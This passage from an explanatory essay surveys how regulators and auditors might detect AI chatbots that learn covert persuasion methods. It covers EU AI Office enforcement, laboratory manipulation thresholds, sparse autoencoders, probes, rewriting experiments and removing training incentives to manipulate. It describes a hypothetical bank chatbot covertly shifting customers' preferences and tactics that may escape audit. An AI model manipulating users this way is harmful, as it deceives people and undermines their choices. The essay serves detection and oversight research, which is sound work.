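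The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has limited capacity to check companies' manipulation tests. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), while the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had asked for 100 in the office's AI safety unit.

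### What the laboratories test for

The leading AI companies have treated manipulation very differently in their safety policies. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially and systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, where severe harm could reasonably be expected. Two months later, the company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it.

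Part of the evidence came from Akbulut and colleagues, whose tests provided the manipulation results in Gemini 3 Pro's model card, the document a company publishes when it releases a model. The card covered the effect on people but not how often the model used manipulative cues, which the researchers published later. Their results are hard to turn into a judgement about severe harm, because an odds ratio of 4.76 for strengthening a preference between two imaginary funds could mean great danger or almost none.

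OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of serious risk, and in 2024 the company rated GPT-4o a borderline medium in that category. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in the framework. It planned to address the risk through rules for how its models behave, limits on their use in political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Such rules can forbid known tactics and uses, but without a measured threshold, a rise in persuasive power from an unknown source would not by itself trigger any safeguards.

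In April 2024, Anthropic measured how persuasive its models were but did not set a threshold. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but considered the capability too poorly understood to include in its commitments.

The Code narrows these differences, at least on paper. All three companies signed it in 2025, and it requires them to define a measurable level of risk for harmful manipulation, whatever their own policies cover. But a laboratory can test only the model it releases. If a bank then trains that model on its customers' reactions, any new method of persuasion will appear after the laboratory's tests, and the Code usually won't cover the bank because it is too small a developer. Article 5 would still apply to the bank, but the guidelines only encourage precautions such as testing, and a regulator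 might learn of the problem only when customers complained.

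## Searching for methods that are on no list

If no listed tactic explains why the bank's savings chatbot sells so many accounts, an auditor could look for the cause in customers' reactions, the wording of the messages or inside the model. The auditor could also examine what the bank rewarded during training, which can reveal a problem even if nobody identifies the tactic.

### Turning reactions into descriptions

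People can sometimes describe a pattern that a program has detected first. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) trained a program to predict from a defendant's mugshot whether a judge would jail that person. The photograph alone accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in the judges' decisions. To find out what the program was using, they generated pairs of similar artificial faces that received different predictions, and asked people to describe how the faces differed. People described differences in how well groomed the faces looked and how heavy they were. The method depends on people being able to notice the difference.

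*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) automated a similar search for text. The method starts from embeddings, the long lists of numbers (1,536 in this case) that a language model uses to represent a piece of text. Each number usually mixes many ideas, so a person learns very little from reading the list. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to convert the list into a new one, in which only a few entries can be active at once, and then rebuild the original from it. The main autoencoder for headlines had 256 entries, or features, and allowed eight to be active per headline. Under this restriction, a feature often comes to stand for one recognisable idea, such as cats or protests.

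The search had three steps:

1. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on headlines from Upworthy, a website that randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article.
2. They selected the 20 features that best predicted which of two headlines had attracted more clicks.
3. They showed GPT-4o headlines in which a feature was strongly or weakly active, asked it to describe the difference, and kept the description that matched the feature best.

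A second model then marked which descriptions applied to headlines that the search had not used. Fifteen of the 20 descriptions predicted clicks. Headlines that mentioned surprise or embarrassment tended to get more clicks, while those that asked the reader a question or praised a community project tended to get fewer. An editor could follow any of these patterns as an instruction.

A description can fail even when the feature behind it predicts clicks well. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much the description can lose:

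gap for the description ≥ gap for the feature − δ

The gap is the difference in average outcome between texts with and without the feature (or the described idea). For a rare feature, δ is roughly 1 minus the smaller of two shares: how often the feature is active when the description applies, and how often the description applies when the feature is active. If a feature has a gap of 0.16 and both shares are 95%, the formula guarantees the description a gap of at least about 0.11. If both shares are 80%, it guarantees nothing, although the description may still work. In a test on restaurant reviews, the best of ten descriptions typically scored 0.79 on a measure that combines the two shares, so an auditor has to test descriptions on new data rather than rely on the proof.

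### How much the descriptions miss

Researchers can estimate how much the descriptions leave unexplained by comparing the descriptions' predictions with those of an opaque model trained on the same reactions. This measures the gap in predictive accuracy rather than in points on an attitude scale.

Movva and colleagues scored their predictions by AUC, on which 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. Their 20 descriptions together scored 0.69. Replacing the embeddings with the autoencoder's features, before GPT-4o tried to describe anything, lowered the score by 0.08, and the later steps together lowered it by less. The embeddings must therefore have scored about 0.77 or more, so the descriptions kept at most about 70% of the embeddings' advantage over guessing. Making the autoencoder larger did not help, perhaps because there were too few headlines to train it.

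Embeddings are also far from the best predictor. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) used the same archive to train an 8-billion-parameter language model on clicks, and tested it on 2,892 later pairs of headlines whose click rates clearly differed.

| Method | Picked the winning headline |
|---|---|
| The 8-billion-parameter model, asked without training on clicks | 53.7% |
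| Classifier using word frequencies | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked | 72.1% |
| Classifier using embeddings | 74.7% |
| The 8-billion-parameter model, trained on clicks | 82.7–87.4%, depending on the training method |

These percentages aren't directly comparable to an AUC of 0.69, because the two studies chose their pairs differently. Running the 20 descriptions on Jung and An's pairs would give a much better estimate of the remainder, but nobody seems to have done this.

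One of those pairs was for an article about a superhero. "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" got clicks from 1.20% of readers, and "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" got clicks from 0.27%. Opus picked the loser and the trained model picked the winner. An explanation suggested afterwards, such as that the winner made readers curious by withholding the superhero's name, is useful only if it helps people pick winners in new pairs. The losing headline also ends in a question, which usually reduces clicks. Opus gave this effect less than half its real weight, and the untrained model favoured questions.

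Sengupta, Marini and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison on other tasks in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*. They gave GPT-4o descriptions that their system had discovered and compared its accuracy with published results for models trained on each task.

| Task | With descriptions | Trained model | Share of the trained model's advantage over guessing |
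|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two tweets was more persuasive | 67.0% | 80.9% | 55% |
| Which of two images people remember better | 60.1% | 75.0% | 40% |
| Which of two page layouts an AI made | 88.0% | 87.2% | All of it |

For tweets, "more persuasive" meant getting more likes. GPT-4o scored 60.5% from the tweets alone, so the descriptions added only 6.5 points. The layout task shows that descriptions don't always fall short.

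A gap like the one for tweets may arise because there are too few descriptions, because yes-or-no labels such as "mentions surprise" are crude, or because the trained model combines familiar features in ways that a simple formula misses. The gap therefore doesn't mean that nearly half of what makes a tweet popular is beyond description.

The headline results support one premise of the argument that AI could learn such methods, namely that the relevant features are stable. When Jung and An trained the embedding classifier only on headlines from before late June 2013 and tested it on pairs from 2015, it lost 3.3 points of accuracy. Training it on equally few recent headlines lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, so the age of the data mattered little. These results are much more consistent than those for political advertisements, though they concern one website's readers. The approach also failed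 to predict another behaviour, how long people would watch a video, as no model given only text did much better than guessing.

### New to the auditor, or new to everyone

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that sparse autoencoders are better at discovering unknown concepts than at detecting known ones. They discuss an evaluation of 113 detection tasks in which classifiers did no better with an autoencoder's features than with the language model's internal activations. An auditor who already suspects a model of using guilt trips should therefore use an ordinary classifier. Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have specified it in advance, even if it is a familiar one such as surprise.

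A search that outputs a list of descriptions can find tactics nobody had thought to check for, but not tactics nobody can describe. An indescribable method would show up, if at all, as a feature that predicts customers' reactions well but that repeated attempts fail to describe accurately. Auditors usually have little use for such a feature and might discard it. They should keep it and show examples to specialists, because the model that wrote the descriptions may have missed something a specialist would recognize.

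The same tools can examine training data before a chatbot learns from it. Peng and colleagues describe a study of the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots, which found that raters often preferred toxic replies and marked down replies that emphasised environmental sustainability. A bank could run a similar check on the messages its customers responded to.

### Searching without being fooled by chance

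An auditor who tests 10,000 features at the usual 5% threshold should expect about 500 false discoveries if none of the features matters. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) offers a procedure for testing that many at once, even with only several hundred texts. The researcher chooses a number k, and the procedure limits the probability of making k or more false discoveries. It leaves the researcher few other choices. Carlson contrasts this with Ludwig and Mullainathan's approach, in which people decide what to test and could favour the results they want.

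Auditors can also compare a chatbot's messages before and after training, without any data on customers. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used this kind of comparison to find that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than nine other models. In a harder test, they hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as baseball rules explained in slang, among 990 ordinary ones. The autoencoder's features revealed the combinations, while a language model asked to find them succeeded only when the texts were in certain orders.

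Only 61,521 of that autoencoder's 65,536 features had descriptions. The researchers suspect that the company that made it removed many features related to harmful content, and an auditor looking for manipulation would need those features.

Even a real correlation can be misleading. Movva and colleagues found that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" predicted that a speaker in the US Congress was a Republican. Sengupta and colleagues showed that the phrase is associated with whichever party has the majority, and that 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. In sessions with a Democratic majority, the relationship reversed. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) attempts to prevent such errors by taking background conditions into account when selecting features.

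Sengupta and colleagues' own system, ExperiGen, uses two AI agents. One proposes a hypothesis, and the other decides how to measure it and runs statistical tests that control for other causes. The first agent then uses the results to refine the hypothesis. Data scientists who reviewed the hypotheses ExperiGen accepted rejected fewer than 5% of them, compared with 20–25% for earlier methods. On a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds, the system found that the first few replies succeeded 19.9% of the time, compared with 9.5% for later replies, a pattern that an analysis of wording alone would have missed. Five professors rated 88% of 25 hypotheses about persuasion on the forum as moderately or strongly novel.

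The team tested one of the system's hypotheses about web design. A company randomly showed visitors either its usual sign-up form or one that was centred and had a soft shadow, and sign-ups rose from about 3,400 to 15,100. This is a large effect from an automatically generated hypothesis, but it concerns a form's appearance, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the centring and the shadow.

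### Rewriting the message

To find out whether a feature causes an effect, an auditor can change the feature and keep everything else the same. Upworthy's tests came close to this for headlines as a whole. In the pairs that Jung and An used, the article, image and opening paragraph were identical, so the difference in clicks must have come from the wording or from chance. But two headlines differ in many ways at once, so the tests don't show which difference mattered.

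Conversations are harder to change one feature at a time. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short, slow messages, it also made far fewer claims. When Costello and colleagues told a model to argue without facts, it told more stories. A cleaner experiment on the savings chatbot would have a second model paraphrase each message, keeping every claim in the same order. Fact-checkers would confirm that the claims were unchanged. Since paraphrasing may itself make a text clearer or duller, the auditor should also paraphrase messages from the chatbot's untrained version and see whether they lose as much of their effect.

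This would be a good way to detect a method made of many tiny wording preferences. In the earlier example with 500 small choices, finding the effect of one choice took about 16 million people per group, but training on four million reactions gained the chatbot 3.4 points in total. A paraphrase that made all 500 choices at random would remove the whole gain, and an experiment with about 550 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the loss. The auditor would then know that the wording had a persuasive effect, but not what about the wording caused it.

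Paraphrasing would miss a method that depends on which facts the chatbot selects or the order in which it gives them. The auditor could test the selection by substituting other relevant facts, and the order by shuffling the original ones.

An auditor with a list of 20 candidate features can test them all in one experiment by randomly including or leaving out each feature in every conversation. Detecting a one-point effect of one feature takes about 12,800 people, so removing the features one at a time in 20 separate experiments would take 256,000. In the combined experiment, the same 12,800 people are enough to estimate all 20 effects because half of them see each feature, provided that the features don't greatly change one another's effects. Simulated users are a poor substitute for these people. Jung and An cite research in which simulated readers exaggerated the effects of rewriting headlines.

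### Looking inside the model

A probe is a simple formula that reads information from a model's internal activity. It multiplies each number in one layer by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Researchers fit the weights using labelled examples.

Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained probes to estimate whether a listener had been persuaded, what the listener's personality was and which strategy the persuader had used. The probes could locate the point in a conversation at which the listener was persuaded. They often did as well as asking a language model directly, and sometimes better, with much less computation.

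The strategy probe can recognise only the strategies in its training labels, but the probe for successful persuasion is not limited to them. An auditor could therefore look for messages after which the persuasion probe's estimate rises sharply and examine those that contain no known tactic. However, the estimate comes from a model reading the conversation, and the model may not detect a method that works on people for reasons absent from its training data. A strong test would be to ask people for their opinion after every message and check whether the probe's estimate moved with their answers. Even a probe that passed would show only that the model holds the information, not that the model uses it to choose its words.

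Researchers can also combine probes and sparse autoencoders to estimate how much of a probe's signal the autoencoder's features miss. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) examines how a language model represents the partisanship of tweets. In one layer, 64 active features at a time captured most, but not all, of what a probe could read from the model's full activity. Researchers could make the same comparison for persuasion.

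### Auditing the training objective

An auditor can also ask whether the chatbot's training gave it a reason to change customers. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, distinguish four factors that definitions of manipulation draw on:

- **Incentive:** Would changing the customer's beliefs or preferences raise the chatbot's reward?
- **Intent:** Does the chatbot behave as if it were pursuing that change?
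- **Covertness:** Is the customer unaware of the influence?
- **Harm:** Does the influence leave her worse off?

One proposed definition calls a system manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. The definition does not require harm, and because it says "as if", an auditor does not have to decide whether software has real intentions. The auditor can check for the incentive by reading the bank's training code, without naming any tactic. To look for intent, the auditor could retrain a copy with a different reward and see whether the influence disappears.

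An incentive to manipulate helps an auditor decide where to look, but it is weak evidence of manipulation, because almost any system trained on sales has one. A chatbot can also manipulate without any incentive from the bank, since its training data includes a great deal of manipulative human writing. Outsiders can't inspect the objective unless the company shows them how it trained the model.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, suggest removing the system's incentive to manipulate. The designer diagrams how the system's actions affect its reward and marks any part, such as the user's preferences, that the system should not use as a means to an end. Training then rewards only the effects that do not pass through the marked parts.

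Suppose a customer would rate the five-year account 40 out of 100 before talking to the chatbot, and 70 after a skilful sales pitch. The pitch earns the chatbot 30 extra points if the reward is her final rating, but nothing if the reward is the rating she would have given without the pitch. Under the second reward, the chatbot can do better only by recommending something that already suits her, such as an instant-access account she would have rated 65. This removes the reward for every method of changing her preferences, including methods nobody has described.

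It also blocks the reward for useful explanations. If the customer gave the account a low rating because she wrongly believed that it charged a monthly fee, correcting her would earn the chatbot nothing. The bank could reward changes of mind that come from learning facts, but then the chatbot could earn the reward with a true statistic carefully chosen to frighten her. The designer would have to decide which changes of mind are legitimate, a question that divides philosophers of manipulation. The method also needs a good estimate of what the customer would have wanted without the chatbot's influence. And removing the incentive to change people does not stop the chatbot from changing them by accident.

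### Who can see the data

Most of these searches need data linking messages to their effects on people, which someone would also need to train a persuasive model. The public Upworthy archive has served both purposes. Movva and colleagues used it to produce readable descriptions, and Jung and An used it to train an opaque click predictor. One version of the predictor still picked the winner 77.8% of the time when trained on only a quarter of its training set, fewer than 1,900 groups of headlines. A predictor of persuasion would probably need more examples, because each conversation has only one noisy outcome, while a headline's click rate averages the reactions of many readers.

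The UK AI Security Institute does not allow researchers to share transcripts of persuasive conversations with third parties. Someone could use the transcripts to train a persuasive model, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that they often contain personal data. The team released measurements calculated from the transcripts, such as the number of claims. Outsiders can use these to check the published results, but they cover only features chosen in advance, so they are of little use for finding features that nobody has named. Releasing embeddings would allow a wider search, but anyone could also train a predictor on them.

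A safer arrangement would let outside auditors run their analysis on the institute's computers and take away only the results. If they found a powerful new tactic and could describe it, they would have to decide how much to publish, because a description that helps a regulator recognise the tactic would also help another company use it.
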